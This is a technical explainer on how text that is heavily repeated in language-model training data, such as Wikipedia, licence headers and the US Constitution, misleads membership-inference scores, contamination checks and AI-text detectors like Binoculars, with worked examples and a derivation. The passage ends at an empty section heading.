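# How text heavily represented in pretraining data confounds judgments of provenance and memorization

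## How some texts come to dominate training data, and what auditors try to infer

A large language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Developers train it on web pages, books, code and reference works, often trillions of words in total. Some of this text is heavily represented, meaning that exact copies, near-copies or close relatives of it occur unusually often in the training data. Examples include Wikipedia articles, software licence headers, the US Constitution and popular novels.

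A trained model gives high probability to text that is heavily represented in its training data. It also gives high probability to other predictable text, including formulaic sentences that appear nowhere in that data. Researchers who examine models from the outside use this probability as evidence of whether a machine wrote a passage, whether a developer trained on a particular book, or whether the answers to a test leaked. Heavy representation can mislead them on each of these questions.

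### From next-token prediction to perplexity

In pretraining, the first and longest phase of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. A token is a word or a piece of a word (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025, *The Common Pile v0.1*). At each position, the model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters to make the token that actually comes next slightly more probable in that context. A passage that occurs a thousand times leads to a thousand such adjustments.

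To score a whole text, one multiplies the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given the tokens before it. Here is a five-token opening with invented probabilities:

| Token | Probability given the preceding tokens | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| The | 1/8 | −2.08 |
| village | 1/64 | −4.16 |
| has | 1/4 | −1.39 |
| a | 1/4 | −1.39 |
| total | 1/8 | −2.08 |

The product is 1/65,536. Products shrink as texts grow longer, so researchers add the logarithms of the probabilities instead (about −11.1) and divide by the number of tokens, which gives −2.22. This average log-probability per token is the usual way to report a text's likelihood. Perplexity is the exponential of the same number with its sign reversed, so lower perplexity means higher likelihood. Here it is e^2.22, or about 9.2, which means the model was roughly as uncertain at each step as if it had to choose among nine equally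 likely tokens.

Suppose the training data contained thousands of village entries with this opening, and the model assigned "total" a probability of 1/2 as a result. Perplexity would drop to 7.0, whether or not this village's entry was among them.

Models also split text into tokens differently, so per-token figures are hard to compare between them. Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021) therefore prefer bits per byte in *The Pile*, which is the negative log-likelihood in base 2 divided by the text's length in bytes. The five tokens above have a total negative log-likelihood of 16 bits and take up 23 bytes, which gives 0.70 bits per byte.

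### Four routes to heavy representation

A text comes to dominate training data most directly when a developer chooses to repeat its source. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper on OpenAI's GPT-3, reports that the developers sampled sources they rated higher more often and accepted a little overfitting in return. Training covered Wikipedia 3.4 times but the much larger filtered web crawl only 0.44 times, so an average Wikipedia sentence appeared nearly eight times as often as an average sentence from the crawl. One full pass over the Pile, an open 825 GiB collection, includes three passes over English Wikipedia, two and a half over Project Gutenberg's old books, and one over code from GitHub. Meta's model LLaMA was trained on most of its data only once, but *LLaMA* (2023) reports about two passes over Wikipedia and books.

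More recent recipes often move the emphasis to a later stage of training. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) documents OLMo 2, a model whose training data the Allen Institute for AI released in full. Mid-training follows pretraining, takes 5 to 10% of the computation, and uses a smaller, more select mix. Wikipedia and Wikibooks together make up about 0.1% of the pretraining mix and as much as 7% of the mid-training mix. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes OLMo 2's successor, whose mid-training mix has no plain Wikipedia text but includes 3 billion tokens of question-and-answer pairs that another language model generated from Wikipedia passages.

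| Training mix | Wikipedia's share | Passes over it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3% | 3.4 | *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* |
| The Pile | 1.53% | 3.0 | Gao and colleagues |
| LLaMA | 4.5% | 2.45 | *LLaMA* |
| OLMo 2, pretraining | about 0.1% | about 1 | *2 OLMo 2 Furious* |
| OLMo 2, mid-training on 50B tokens | 7.11% | 1 | *2 OLMo 2 Furious* |
| OLMo 2, mid-training on 100B tokens | 3.57% | 1 | *2 OLMo 2 Furious* |
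| OLMo 2, mid-training on 300B tokens | 4.86% | 4 | *2 OLMo 2 Furious* |
| Olmo 3, pretraining | 0.04% | under 1 | *Olmo 3* |
| Olmo 3, mid-training | 3.0%, as generated questions and answers | not applicable | *Olmo 3* |

These figures understate Wikipedia's presence because other web pages quote and mirror it. They are available only because the developers published them. *What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) points out that the developers of GPT-4 and PaLM 2 disclosed little about the sources, size or contents of their data.

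Text gets copied across the web without any developer's help. Constitutions, scripture and the licence notices at the head of source-code files spread because people need the exact wording, but the most repeated passages tend not to be famous. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) reports that one 61-word passage of filler about wedding designs appears 61,036 times in C4, a cleaned web crawl of some 360 million documents. In OSCAR, another web corpus, Elazar and colleagues found that the most frequent duplicate is a notice telling visitors to register before they log in, which occurs 1.8 million times. In the same survey, about half of the documents in RedPajama, an open imitation of LLaMA's data, had an exact copy in the corpus. So did more than 60% of the documents in the Pile (139 million), though deliberate repetition accounts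 for much of that total. An auditor who tests only famous texts will miss most of the text that is heavily repeated in a model's training data.

Near-duplicate passages differ only in small edits, formatting or tokenization, so an exact search does not match them. Lee and colleagues classed 3.04% of the documents in C4 as near-duplicates, and 13.63% of those in RealNews, a news corpus in which the same article often appears on several sites. One C4 cluster had 250,933 members. Much of the near-duplicate text came from templates, such as airline pages that differ only in the cities and dates. In Wikipedia, only 0.39% of documents were near-duplicates. Comparing whole documents can miss a paragraph quoted in an otherwise original page. Lee and colleagues also searched for any stretch of 50 tokens that recurs word for word, and found that such stretches covered 7.18% of the tokens in C4 and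 19.4% of those in RealNews.

In the last route, many documents share one form but differ in content, and no particular document is copied. *INGENIOUS* (2023), a paper on selecting training data, gives two encyclopedia passages about different villages. Each opens by citing the United States Census Bureau and giving the village's total area, then lists the numbers of people, households and families in the same order. The figures differ, with 377 people in one village and 801 in the other. Program files similarly repeat import statements and standard function signatures, and research papers repeat the stock phrases of proofs.

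Filters increase the share of some of these forms in training data. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) rebuilt the classifier that GPT-3's developers used to select web pages. The classifier learns to distinguish Wikipedia, books and popular web articles from random web text, and gives higher scores to pages that resemble the first group. According to *Dolma* (2024), LLaMA's developers measured each page's perplexity under a small language model to gauge its similarity to Wikipedia. Such filters therefore favour encyclopedic prose, even from sites with no connection to Wikipedia. But the favoured form can change, as with Olmo 3, whose classifier uses chat transcripts, instruction data and plain-language answers as its examples of good text.

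### What deduplication removes and leaves

Developers usually try to remove surplus copies before training. *Olmo 3* describes three steps. The first uses a hash, a short fingerprint of each web document, to find and remove exact copies, which cut the pool from 38.7 billion documents to 12.8 billion. The second removes near-duplicates, leaving 9.8 billion. The third deletes repeated stretches of 500 bytes or more inside the remaining documents, about 14% of the text. On the Pile, near-duplicate removal alone reduced 300 billion tokens to 207 billion, according to *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024).

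The second step generally relies on MinHash, which estimates the Jaccard index of two documents from a small sample of hashed n-grams (runs of n consecutive tokens) and so avoids comparing every pair in full. The Jaccard index is the number of distinct n-grams the two documents share, divided by the number of distinct n-grams in either. With the settings of Lee and colleagues, two documents with index *s* become candidates for removal with probability 1 − (1 − *s*^20)^450. This probability is 99.5% for an index of 0.8 but only 1.6% for an index of 0.6. The cutoff is sharp by design, and a page that borrows half its text from another will normally stay.

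Much repetition therefore survives deduplication. Elazar and colleagues found no two identical documents in C4, yet the wedding passage occurs 61,036 times in that corpus. Whether a corpus is free of duplicates depends on the unit compared. A Bible verse or a one-line licence notice is shorter than 500 bytes, so a search for long repeats will miss it unless it is part of a longer repeated passage. Deduplication barely affects the fourth route, because removing copies of one village's entry leaves the thousands of entries about other villages in place.

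Deduplication also seems to work least well on very frequent text. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) compared models trained on C4 with and without deduplication. Among sequences that occurred fewer than 35 times in the original data, deduplication reduced the share memorized from 3.6% to 1.2%. It made no difference for sequences with more than about 100 occurrences. The paper's explanation, a plausible conjecture, is that any method fast enough for hundreds of gigabytes misses some copies, and is more likely to miss some when a text has many variants.

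Developers may reintroduce repetition after deduplication. After its three deduplication steps, the Olmo 3 team repeated the best-scoring web pages up to seven times and discarded the worst. In such a case, "deduplicated" describes the pool from which pages were drawn, and auditors can infer little from the label about how often the model trained on a given page.

### The four questions

Auditors ask four questions about a text and a model. The first is about provenance, meaning who or what wrote the text. Some detectors use low perplexity as a sign of machine authorship, and have flagged the US Constitution for that reason.

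The second is whether the text was in the training data. Membership inference means deciding this from the model's behaviour. A text is a member if it was in the given model's training data and a non-member otherwise. In *OLMO-DETECT*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) give each text *x* and model M a score *s*(*x*; M), and classify the text as a member if the score reaches a threshold λ. Likelihood is the simplest such score.

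The third question is whether the training data included a benchmark's questions or answers, which is called contamination. Heavily represented sources make contamination likely. GPT-3's developers dropped four standard language-modelling tests drawn from Wikipedia because the training data contained them entirely.

Data attribution, the fourth, means identifying which training documents caused a given output. A document counts as a cause if the output would have been different without it. Kandpal and colleagues call data attribution an active area of research.

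The answers to these questions can differ for a single text, such as the First Amendment. People wrote it, and any model trained on a broad English web crawl has almost certainly trained on it. A civics test that quotes it would look contaminated even if the test's questions were new. Removing one copy from the training data would probably not change the model's output. The useful quantity here is the expected count, which is the number of copies one would expect in a training set of a given size, whether or not a particular copy was added.

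### How auditors measure success

A test with a threshold can miss positives or wrongly flag negatives, so two rates describe it. The true-positive rate is the share of positives that the test flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of negatives that it flags. A stricter threshold lowers both. If a membership test flags 60 of 100 members and 20 of 100 non-members, its true-positive rate is 60% and its false-positive rate is 20%.

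AUC summarizes performance over all thresholds as the chance that a randomly chosen positive scores above a randomly chosen negative. If two members (positives) score 0.9 and 0.6, and two non-members (negatives) score 0.7 and 0.3, the member scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0.

All of these numbers depend on the choice of negatives. A threshold that rarely flags unseen blog posts may often flag unseen encyclopedia entries, because the entries are more predictable. Auditors commonly correct for this in two ways. One is to use matched controls, which are known non-members that resemble the tested text in source, length, style and difficulty. The other is to use a reference model to estimate how likely the text would be without the training exposure in question, then subtract its log-probability from the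 tested model's. The subtraction removes ordinary predictability only if the reference model did not train on the same text, which is a hard condition to meet for Wikipedia or the Constitution.

Where the training data is open, an auditor can search it directly. Shi and colleagues measure n-gram overlap as the share of a text's 13-grams that occur anywhere in the corpus:

η = (13-grams of the text found in the corpus) / (all 13-grams of the text)

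A text of 20 tokens has eight 13-grams, and if two of them occur in the corpus, η is 25%. Checking this against trillions of tokens requires an index. Infini-gram, the index used for this, is built on a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. Identical passages end up next to each other, so a program can find and count every occurrence of a phrase of any length without reading the whole corpus.

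Heavily represented text also makes it hard to use overlap to tell whether a document is in the corpus. When Shi and colleagues selected non-members for OLMo 2, they accepted a candidate only if its overlap, η, was below 20%. No candidate passed among arXiv papers or in a collection of mathematical proofs and code. Shared phrasing and formulas are a likely reason, though some candidates may have had real copies in the corpus. A match in the index shows only that the same 13 tokens occur somewhere in the corpus, not that the document does. Outsiders can't run even this check on a closed model, because they have only its outputs and, sometimes, its probabilities.

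## Why a likelihood score cannot tell one copy from many

An auditor can't judge whether a model's probability for a text is suspiciously high without knowing how high it would have been anyway. Koike, Dugan and colleagues (2026) formalized this requirement in *Machine Text Detectors are Membership Inference Attacks*, proving that, under idealized conditions, the same ratio gives the best possible test for both machine authorship and membership in the training data.

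### One ratio for two questions

To judge authorship, an auditor has to decide whether a text *x* came from the model or from a person. Let *p* be the probability that the model produces *x*, and let *q* be the probability of *x* under human writing, an imagined distribution over everything people write. Under the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a statistical result from 1933, no test with the same false-positive rate has a higher true-positive rate than one that thresholds the ratio of the text's probabilities under the two hypotheses, here *p*/*q*. Low perplexity indicates only that *p* is high. A text that people reproduce often also has a high *q*, which lowers the ratio.

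The ratio also limits how accurately a test can determine authorship. When human and machine texts are equally common, the best test beats guessing by at most √(*D*/8), where *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(*q*/*p*) over human-written texts. If *D* is 0.02, no detector can exceed 55% accuracy. If a model imitated human writing perfectly, *p* would equal *q* for every text, and no detector could do better than guessing.

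For membership, the two hypotheses concern a training set of N documents. Under the null hypothesis, all N are random draws from human writing. Under the alternative, N − 1 are random draws and the remaining document is *x*, which someone added on purpose. Applying the lemma requires the probability of the observed model under each hypothesis, and nobody can compute that for a real network.

Koike and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming a model with unlimited capacity that fits its training data perfectly. Such a model gives every document a probability equal to its share of the training set, so if *x* occurs *k* times among *N* documents, *p* = *k*/*N*, and the auditor can calculate *k* from *p*. Nothing else about the model gives the auditor more evidence, because once *k* is fixed, the other *N* − *k* documents follow the same distribution under both hypotheses.

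It remains to compare how probable *k* copies are in each case. Under the null hypothesis, the count follows a binomial distribution:

P(*k* without the added copy) = C(N, *k*) · *q*^*k* · (1 − *q*)^(N−*k*)

Under the alternative, one copy is certain, and the other N − 1 draws have to supply the remaining *k* − 1:

P(*k* with the added copy) = C(N−1, *k*−1) · *q*^(*k*−1) · (1 − *q*)^(N−*k*)

Now divide the second line by the first. The powers of (1 − *q*) cancel, the powers of *q* leave 1/*q*, and the binomial coefficients leave *k*/N:

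ratio = *k* / (N*q*)

The best membership statistic is the observed count, *k*, divided by the expected count, N*q*. Since *k* = N*p*, this equals *p*/*q*, the same ratio as for authorship.

### The same extra copy in two cases

Suppose we add one copy each of a private note and a famous text to an otherwise typical training set of a billion documents. The note has a *q* of one in a trillion, and the famous text has a *q* of one in a million.

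| | Private note | Famous text |
|---|---|---|
| Expected count (N*q*) | 0.001 | 1,000 |
| Observed count (*k*) | 1 | 1,001 |
| Model's probability (*k*/N) | 1 in a billion | about 1 in a million |
| Observed divided by expected | 1,000 | 1.001 |
| Standard deviation of the count by chance | 0.03 | 32 |

An auditor who flags any training set with at least one copy of the note will catch every case in which someone added it and wrongly flag about one set in a thousand. For the famous text, chance alone moves the count by about 32 in either direction (the square root of 1,000), far more than the one extra copy does, so even the best test would have an AUC of only about 0.509. The model's raw probability ranks the two texts in the wrong order, because it is about a thousand times higher for the famous text, while the evidence for an added copy is about a thousand times stronger for the note.

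A ratio of 1.001 is uninformative about whether the model trained on one particular copy of the famous text, such as the one on a given publisher's website. It isn't evidence that the model never trained on the text. With an expected count of 1,000, at least one copy is practically certain, and an auditor could conclude this without querying the model.

### What real training changes

The idealized model only memorizes, so it gives zero probability to every document outside its training set, including a new village entry that differs from a known one by a single figure. A real model also generalizes, so part of a text's probability comes from similar documents, and *p* no longer determines *k*. The derivation also treats the documents as independent draws, but a developer who makes three passes over Wikipedia adds copies in threes, and a syndicated news story can add many at once. An auditor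 who ignores this will underestimate both the expected number of copies and how much that number varies.

Real models also don't reproduce passages in proportion to the number of copies in their training data. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, generated large amounts of text with models of 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters and counted how often passages from the training data appeared in it. An ideal memorizer would produce a passage with ten copies ten times as often as a passage with one. The real models produced ten-copy passages about 1,000 times as often on average, and very rarely produced single-copy passages.

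They then tried three membership scores on text generated by one of the models. The scores were close to chance for passages that occurred once in training, while AUC reached 0.90 for passages with many copies. This is compatible with the ratio of 1.001 above because the negatives in this experiment had no copies in the training data, and telling many copies from none is far easier than detecting one more copy among a thousand. This result also means that a good average score on a mixed set of members may come mostly from the heavily repeated ones. *Hubble* (2025), a suite of models for studying memorization, allows a cleaner comparison because its developers inserted test passages a random number of times, including zero.

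Koike and colleagues also note that *p*/*q* approaches the best possible membership test only after many passes over the data, whereas developers usually make about one. They add that after about one pass, some other statistic might do better than the model's probability.

The likelihood ratio attack, or LiRA, comes closer to making the missing comparison. The auditor trains many reference models on random subsets of the data, so that some include *x* and others don't, and checks which group the tested model's loss (negative log-likelihood) on *x* resembles. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models of up to a billion parameters and used 128 reference models per attack. When models were trained for one pass over an amount of data suited to their size, the attack's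 AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699. For a 44-million-parameter model, AUC was 0.620 after one pass over the full dataset and 0.744 after two passes over half of it, the same number of training tokens.

A single exposure leaves a weak trace even when the auditor can retrain the model with and without the text. In these experiments, the verdict for many texts could change with the random seed that set the order of the training data. No outsider can afford 128 retrainings of a commercial model, so scores that need less compute rely on a rougher comparison.

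### What each score puts in place of human writing

Computing *q* would require the distribution of human writing, which nobody has. Most membership scores substitute a more convenient quantity, and some omit *q*. In the table, *p*ₜ is the model's probability for token *t* given the tokens before it, and L(*x*) is the model's loss, the average of −log *p*ₜ over the text.

| Score | Formula | Stand-in for *q* |
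|---|---|---|
| Loss | L(*x*) | none |
| Zlib ratio | L(*x*) / Z(*x*), where Z is the compressed size in bits | how well the text compresses |
| Reference ratio | L(*x*) − L_ref(*x*) | another model's loss on the same text |
| Neighbour comparison | L(*x*) − (1/n) Σ L(*x̃*ᵢ), over n reworded versions *x̃*ᵢ | the same model's loss on the reworded versions |
| Min-K% | average of log *p*ₜ over the k% least probable tokens | none |
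| Min-K%++ | average of (log *p*ₜ − μₜ)/σₜ over the k% lowest values | the model's own spread over possible next tokens |
| DC-PDD | average of min(*a*, −*p*ₜ · log *f*ₜ) over the first occurrence of each token | *f*ₜ, the token's frequency in a public corpus |

Low values of the first four scores suggest membership, as do high values of the last three.

Thresholding the loss amounts to assuming that all texts have the same *q*. For *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), researchers generated 200,000 samples from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and inspected those with the lowest perplexity. They found the complete MIT software licence, which occurs thousands of times in the training data, and several hundred copies of one streaming site's user guidelines. All the memorized text they identified this way had probably occurred many times in training. Most of the false positives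 were samples that repeated the same phrase, which is easy for language models to predict.

The same researchers also tried the **zlib ratio**, which divides the model's loss by the size of the text after compression with zlib, a standard compression program. Zlib compresses repetition within the text, so the ratio corrects well for a phrase that someone has pasted fifty times, but the compressed size doesn't depend on how often the text occurs elsewhere. Suppose a famous paragraph and an obscure one of the same length both compress to 2,000 bits, and the model's loss is 0.1 on the famous paragraph and 3.0 on the obscure one. After dividing both losses by 2,000, the obscure paragraph's score is still thirty times higher.

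A reference ratio subtracts another model's loss from the tested model's or, in some versions, divides the two. It is the most direct substitute for *q* because it uses an actual probability for the whole text. According to *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), the reference model's training data should come from the same distribution as the tested model's but barely overlap with it, which is hard to arrange because developers tend to collect whatever they can from the web. The researchers had to choose a reference model by trial and error, and most of those they tried performed poorly.

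If the tested model and the reference model both trained on the First Amendment and each has a loss of 0.1 on it, the difference is zero and the text looks like a non-member. That conclusion is reasonable if the question is whether the tested model trained on one additional copy, but wrong if the question is whether it trained on the text at all. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* introduced the comparison to filter out very common text, so an auditor who applies it to famous works is using a method designed to exclude them. The paper used smaller versions of GPT-2 as references, on the theory that a small model memorizes fewer rare texts. With a small reference, though, a gap in loss may reflect the larger model's greater capacity and be weak evidence of the number of copies.

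The choice of reference data matters even under controlled conditions. In *Membership Inference Attacks against Language Models via Neighbourhood Comparison*, Mattern, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-2 on 60,000 news summaries, then tried to identify which summaries it had been trained on. Using a reference model trained on other summaries from the same collection, they identified 18.9% of the training summaries at a 1% false-positive rate. With reference models trained on other news data, they identified less than 5%. On Wikipedia text, the rate fell from 11.7% with a similarly matched reference to 1.2% with the original GPT-2, barely above the 1% expected from guessing.

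Mattern and colleagues proposed comparing a text with its "neighbours" instead of using a reference model. A second language model makes about 100 neighbours, each by replacing a word in the text with a plausible alternative. The method assumes that people would be about equally likely to write the original and its neighbours, so a much lower loss on the original suggests that the model being tested was trained on it. The assumption is reasonable for an ordinary sentence in a news report but fails for fixed wording. People write "We the People of the United States" far more often than "We the Citizens of the United States", and any good model of English will reflect the difference. An essay that quotes the Constitution at length would therefore look like training data even if it was written after the model was trained.

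Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023) introduced Min-K% in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* as a score that needs neither the training distribution nor another model. They reasoned that an unseen text usually contains a few words to which the model gives very low probability, while a text from the training data contains fewer. Min-K% averages the log-probabilities of only the least probable K% of tokens, and 20% worked best in their trials. In the five-token village opening from the previous section, 20% is one token, "village", with a log-probability of −4.16. If thousands of other village entries raised its probability from 1/64 to 1/8, the score would rise to −2.08, whether or not this entry was in the training data.

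Common vocabulary has a similar effect. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models*, construct an example in which an unseen text made of everyday words such as "boys" and "great" scores −0.88, while a training text with words such as "erudite" and "conundrum" scores −2.94. Min-K% therefore wrongly ranks the unseen text as more likely to be training data.

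In *Min-K%++*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) adjust each token's log-probability for the model's uncertainty at that position. They argue that training tends to make the actual next token a peak of the predicted distribution, so its probability should be judged relative to the alternatives. The score takes the token's log-probability, subtracts μₜ, the average log-probability of a next token drawn from the model's own predictions, and divides by σₜ, the standard deviation. For example, suppose the vocabulary has ten tokens and the actual next token has a probability of 0.2. If the other nine share the rest equally, the token is the peak and scores +2.0. If one rival has 0.72 and the other eight have 0.01 each, it scores −0.57.

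This adjustment uses only information from the tested model, so it includes no estimate of how many copies to expect. The score also does not keep rising as copies accumulate. When the other tokens share the remaining probability equally, the formula reduces to √((1 − *p*ₜ)/*p*ₜ), which is 2.0 at a probability of 0.2 but only 0.1 at 0.99. A passage the model has memorized will therefore score near zero on every token. It still tends to rank above ordinary prose, whose lowest token scores are negative, but a passage with ten thousand copies in the training data may score no higher than one with a few dozen.

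DC-PDD, the divergence-based calibration method that Zhang, Zhang and colleagues propose, uses outside information about token frequency. They count single tokens in about 15 gigabytes of public web text and give more weight to rare tokens that the model predicts confidently. A cap, *a*, limits each token's contribution so that a few don't dominate the score. Only the first occurrence of each token in the text being tested counts, because it makes later ones easier to predict.

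This corrects for common words but not for common sequences of words. Suppose "Tranquility" makes up one token in ten million. In "insure domestic Tranquility", from the preamble to the Constitution, the model predicts it with near certainty because so many documents quote the phrase. With a probability of 0.99, the token contributes about 16 to the score before the cap, while an equally well-predicted "the" that makes up one token in twenty contributes about 3. The phrase's fame therefore counts as strong evidence of membership, even for a new document that quotes the preamble.

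The cap can also remove much of the frequency information. It was 10 for books but 0.01 for Wikipedia and patents. At 0.01, "the" reaches the cap once the model gives it a probability of about 0.3%, and "Tranquility" at about 0.06%. The score is then close to a count of the distinct tokens to which the model gives at least a small probability, which is nearly all of them in a heavily represented text.

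### When a membership test detects machine writing

If the ideal statistic is the same for authorship and membership, a score that approximates it well should do well at both. Koike and colleagues tested this by ranking 15 methods by AUC on each task. They used five kinds of text and five sizes of the Pythia model for membership, and eight kinds of text and three open models for machine-text detection. The rank correlation was 0.66 across all 15 methods and 0.78 among the ten that did best on membership. Binoculars, a machine-text detector, ranked first on both tasks.

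The researchers point out that the theorem doesn't predict this correlation, because it concerns only the best possible statistic. Some of the correlation is also built in, because neighbour comparison and a detector called DetectGPT are the same calculation under two names and had identical membership results. Still, a correlation this strong across methods from two separate fields is good evidence that they respond to much the same thing.

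An auditor can run into this overlap by accident. Human-written non-members are hard to find, so some researchers have used machine-generated text instead, since it is new by construction. Naseh and Mireshghallah (2025), in *Synthetic Data Can Mislead Evaluations*, tested this practice on GPT-Neo, an open model with 2.7 billion parameters. They took the first 30 tokens of each human-written non-member, had another model continue the passage to as many as 200 tokens, and left the members unchanged.

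| Non-members (Wikipedia) | Loss | Min-K% | Min-K%++ | Reference ratio | Zlib ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 0.657 | 0.650 | 0.637 | 0.606 | 0.623 |
| Generated by GPT-Neo itself | 0.238 | 0.080 | 0.024 | 0.061 | 0.687 |
| Generated by Llama 3.1 8B | 0.198 | 0.169 | 0.126 | 0.593 | 0.746 |
| Generated by GPT-3.5 | 0.387 | 0.332 | 0.262 | 0.613 | 0.650 |

The AUC fell from 0.657 to 0.198, which means that unseen text generated by Llama looked more like training data than a real member did in about 80% of pairs. Language models generate text by choosing probable tokens, so even a different model can find that text more probable than Wikipedia articles it was trained on. The reversal was less consistent on arXiv papers, where the AUC for loss stayed above 0.5 for text from Llama 2 and GPT-3.5.

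Naseh and Mireshghallah describe the zlib ratio as the exception and suggest that compression may make a test more robust. Koike and colleagues found that machine-generated text compresses better than human writing, so dividing by the compressed size cancels much of the machine text's advantage in likelihood. This is a less encouraging possible explanation, and it fits the zlib ratio's fall from tenth place on membership to fourteenth on detection. The ratio's AUC on Wikipedia was 0.623 with human-written non-members but 0.958 with non-members generated by Llama 2. The members and the tested model were the same in both comparisons, so the gain must come from the machine text, and an auditor who took 0.958 as the test's accuracy would badly overrate the test.

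## Why AI-text detectors flag famous human writing

A screenshot that went viral in April 2023 showed that GPTZero, a commercial AI-text detector, had labelled part of the US Constitution "likely to be written entirely by AI". Ars Technica's *Why AI detectors think the US Constitution was written by AI* (2023) reports that passages from the Bible got the same result. A rival detector, ZeroGPT, also labelled the Constitution machine-generated, and OpenAI's classifier rated it unclear.

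GPTZero's creator, Edward Tian, told Ars Technica that GPTZero flags the Constitution because it appears repeatedly in the training data of many language models. The models learn to produce similar text, and GPTZero flags text that a language model is likely to produce. At the time, GPTZero measured perplexity and "burstiness", the variation in sentence length and structure. The article also notes that people can write low-perplexity prose without copying anyone, especially in legal and academic styles. Because the Constitution is both widely copied and formal, it is unclear from this case which property triggered the verdict.

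### How Binoculars scores a memorized token

The mechanism is easier to examine in Binoculars, a detector introduced in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild et al., 2024), because its formula is public. Binoculars addresses a weakness of plain perplexity. If someone asks ChatGPT for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist, the answer contains many unlikely words. A detector that measures the answer's perplexity without the request gets a high score and classifies the text as human. Binoculars therefore compares the text's perplexity with the perplexity expected if a language model had chosen the word at each position.

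It uses Falcon-7B and its instruction-tuned version, Falcon-7B-Instruct. Let *a*(v) be the probability that Falcon-7B-Instruct gives to token v at some position, and *b*(v) the probability that Falcon-7B gives to the same token there.

log-perplexity = average over positions of −log *a*(actual token)

log-cross-perplexity = average over positions of −Σ *b*(v) · log *a*(v), summed over every token v in the vocabulary

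score = log-perplexity / log-cross-perplexity

A score below 0.901 counts as machine-written. Human writing averages about 1, and the capybara text scores 0.73.

If both models have memorized a passage, each might give the right next token a probability of 0.99 and spread the remaining 0.01 evenly over 100 others, at 0.0001 each. The numerator is then −ln 0.99, or about 0.010. The denominator is 0.99 × 0.010 + 0.01 × 9.21, or about 0.102. The ratio is about 0.10, far into the machine-written range.

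The denominator is ten times larger because it includes the 1% chance that a different token comes next. A text that departed from the models' first choice 1% of the time would also have a numerator of about 0.102, and so a ratio of about 1. Dividing by cross-perplexity therefore corrects for predictable contexts, such as the fixed frame of a village entry, as long as the text varies about as much as the models expect. But a memorized passage uses the most probable token nearly every time, and the division can't correct for that. Cross-perplexity comes entirely from the two models and includes no estimate of how often people reproduce the text.

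Binoculars averages over the whole text before dividing, which limits the effect of short quotations. Suppose half the tokens in an essay come from a memorized passage, with the values above, and the other half are ordinary prose with 3.0 in both numerator and denominator. The score is 0.97, well within the range classified as human. Memorization dominates the score only when nearly all of the text is predictable.

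### Eleven famous texts

Hans and colleagues tested Binoculars on 11 texts that language models were likely to have memorized.

| Text | Log-perplexity | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Constitution | 0.67 | 0.760 | machine |
| "I have a dream" speech | 1.00 | 0.810 | machine |
| *Cosmos* series, excerpt | 2.39 | 0.845 | machine |
| "Blowin' in the Wind" | 1.12 | 0.917 | human |
| Oscar Wilde quotation | 2.92 | 0.949 | human |
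| *White Night*, excerpt | 2.69 | 0.956 | human |
| "Wish You Were Here" | 2.50 | 0.964 | human |
| *Harry Potter*, excerpt | 2.59 | 0.965 | human |
| *A Tale of Two Cities*, first chapter | 2.72 | 0.989 | human |
| *Crime and Punishment*, excerpt | 2.88 | 0.989 | human |
| "To Fall in Love With You" | 3.30 | 1.010 | human |

Three of the 11 fall on the machine side, and they would do so even at the stricter threshold of about 0.85 that *Gen-Review* (2025), a study of machine-written peer reviews, used. Eleven hand-picked texts can't give an error rate, but their perplexities help show whether memorization explains the low scores. Only three texts have a log-perplexity below 1.2, low enough to suggest that the models have nearly memorized them, and Binoculars flags two of these. The *Cosmos* excerpt has about the same perplexity as *Harry Potter*, so memorization is a poor explanation for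 its low Binoculars score. Most of the famous texts look like ordinary human writing to a seven-billion-parameter model. A larger scoring model might have memorized more of them, but Hans and colleagues lacked the computing power to test models above 30 billion parameters.

Two Bob Dylan songs on the list, the famous "Blowin' in the Wind" and the unreleased "To Fall in Love With You," also form a rough matched pair. The famous song scores 0.09 lower and clears the threshold by less than 0.02. With only one pair, differences in wording could account for some of that gap.

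Hans and colleagues defend the result by arguing that Binoculars estimates whether a language model could have produced a text, and that a model could well produce the Constitution. Memorized text is both human-written and likely model output. Their argument describes the score fairly but doesn't justify the label "AI-written", because the best test of authorship also needs the text's probability under human writing, which is high for the Constitution. As they note, the flag may be acceptable in plagiarism checks, where a submission that reproduces a famous speech is unoriginal whoever typed it. It does harm when developers filter machine-generated text out of a training corpus, because they would discard the Constitution and keep obscure prose. A low score on much-copied text is also almost no evidence that a particular person used a chatbot.

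Detectors can flag predictable writing even when it isn't famous. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) recounts a test by Weixin Liang and colleagues, who ran seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors flagged 61.3% of the essays, and at least one detector flagged 89 of the 91. After an AI system revised the essays, the average fell to 11.6%. Limited vocabulary is a more likely cause of the false flags than memorization, since no model had memorized these essays the way models memorize the Constitution. Binoculars did much better on a different collection of learners' essays, with an accuracy of 99.67% in a test by Hans and colleagues.

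### Detectors that learn from examples

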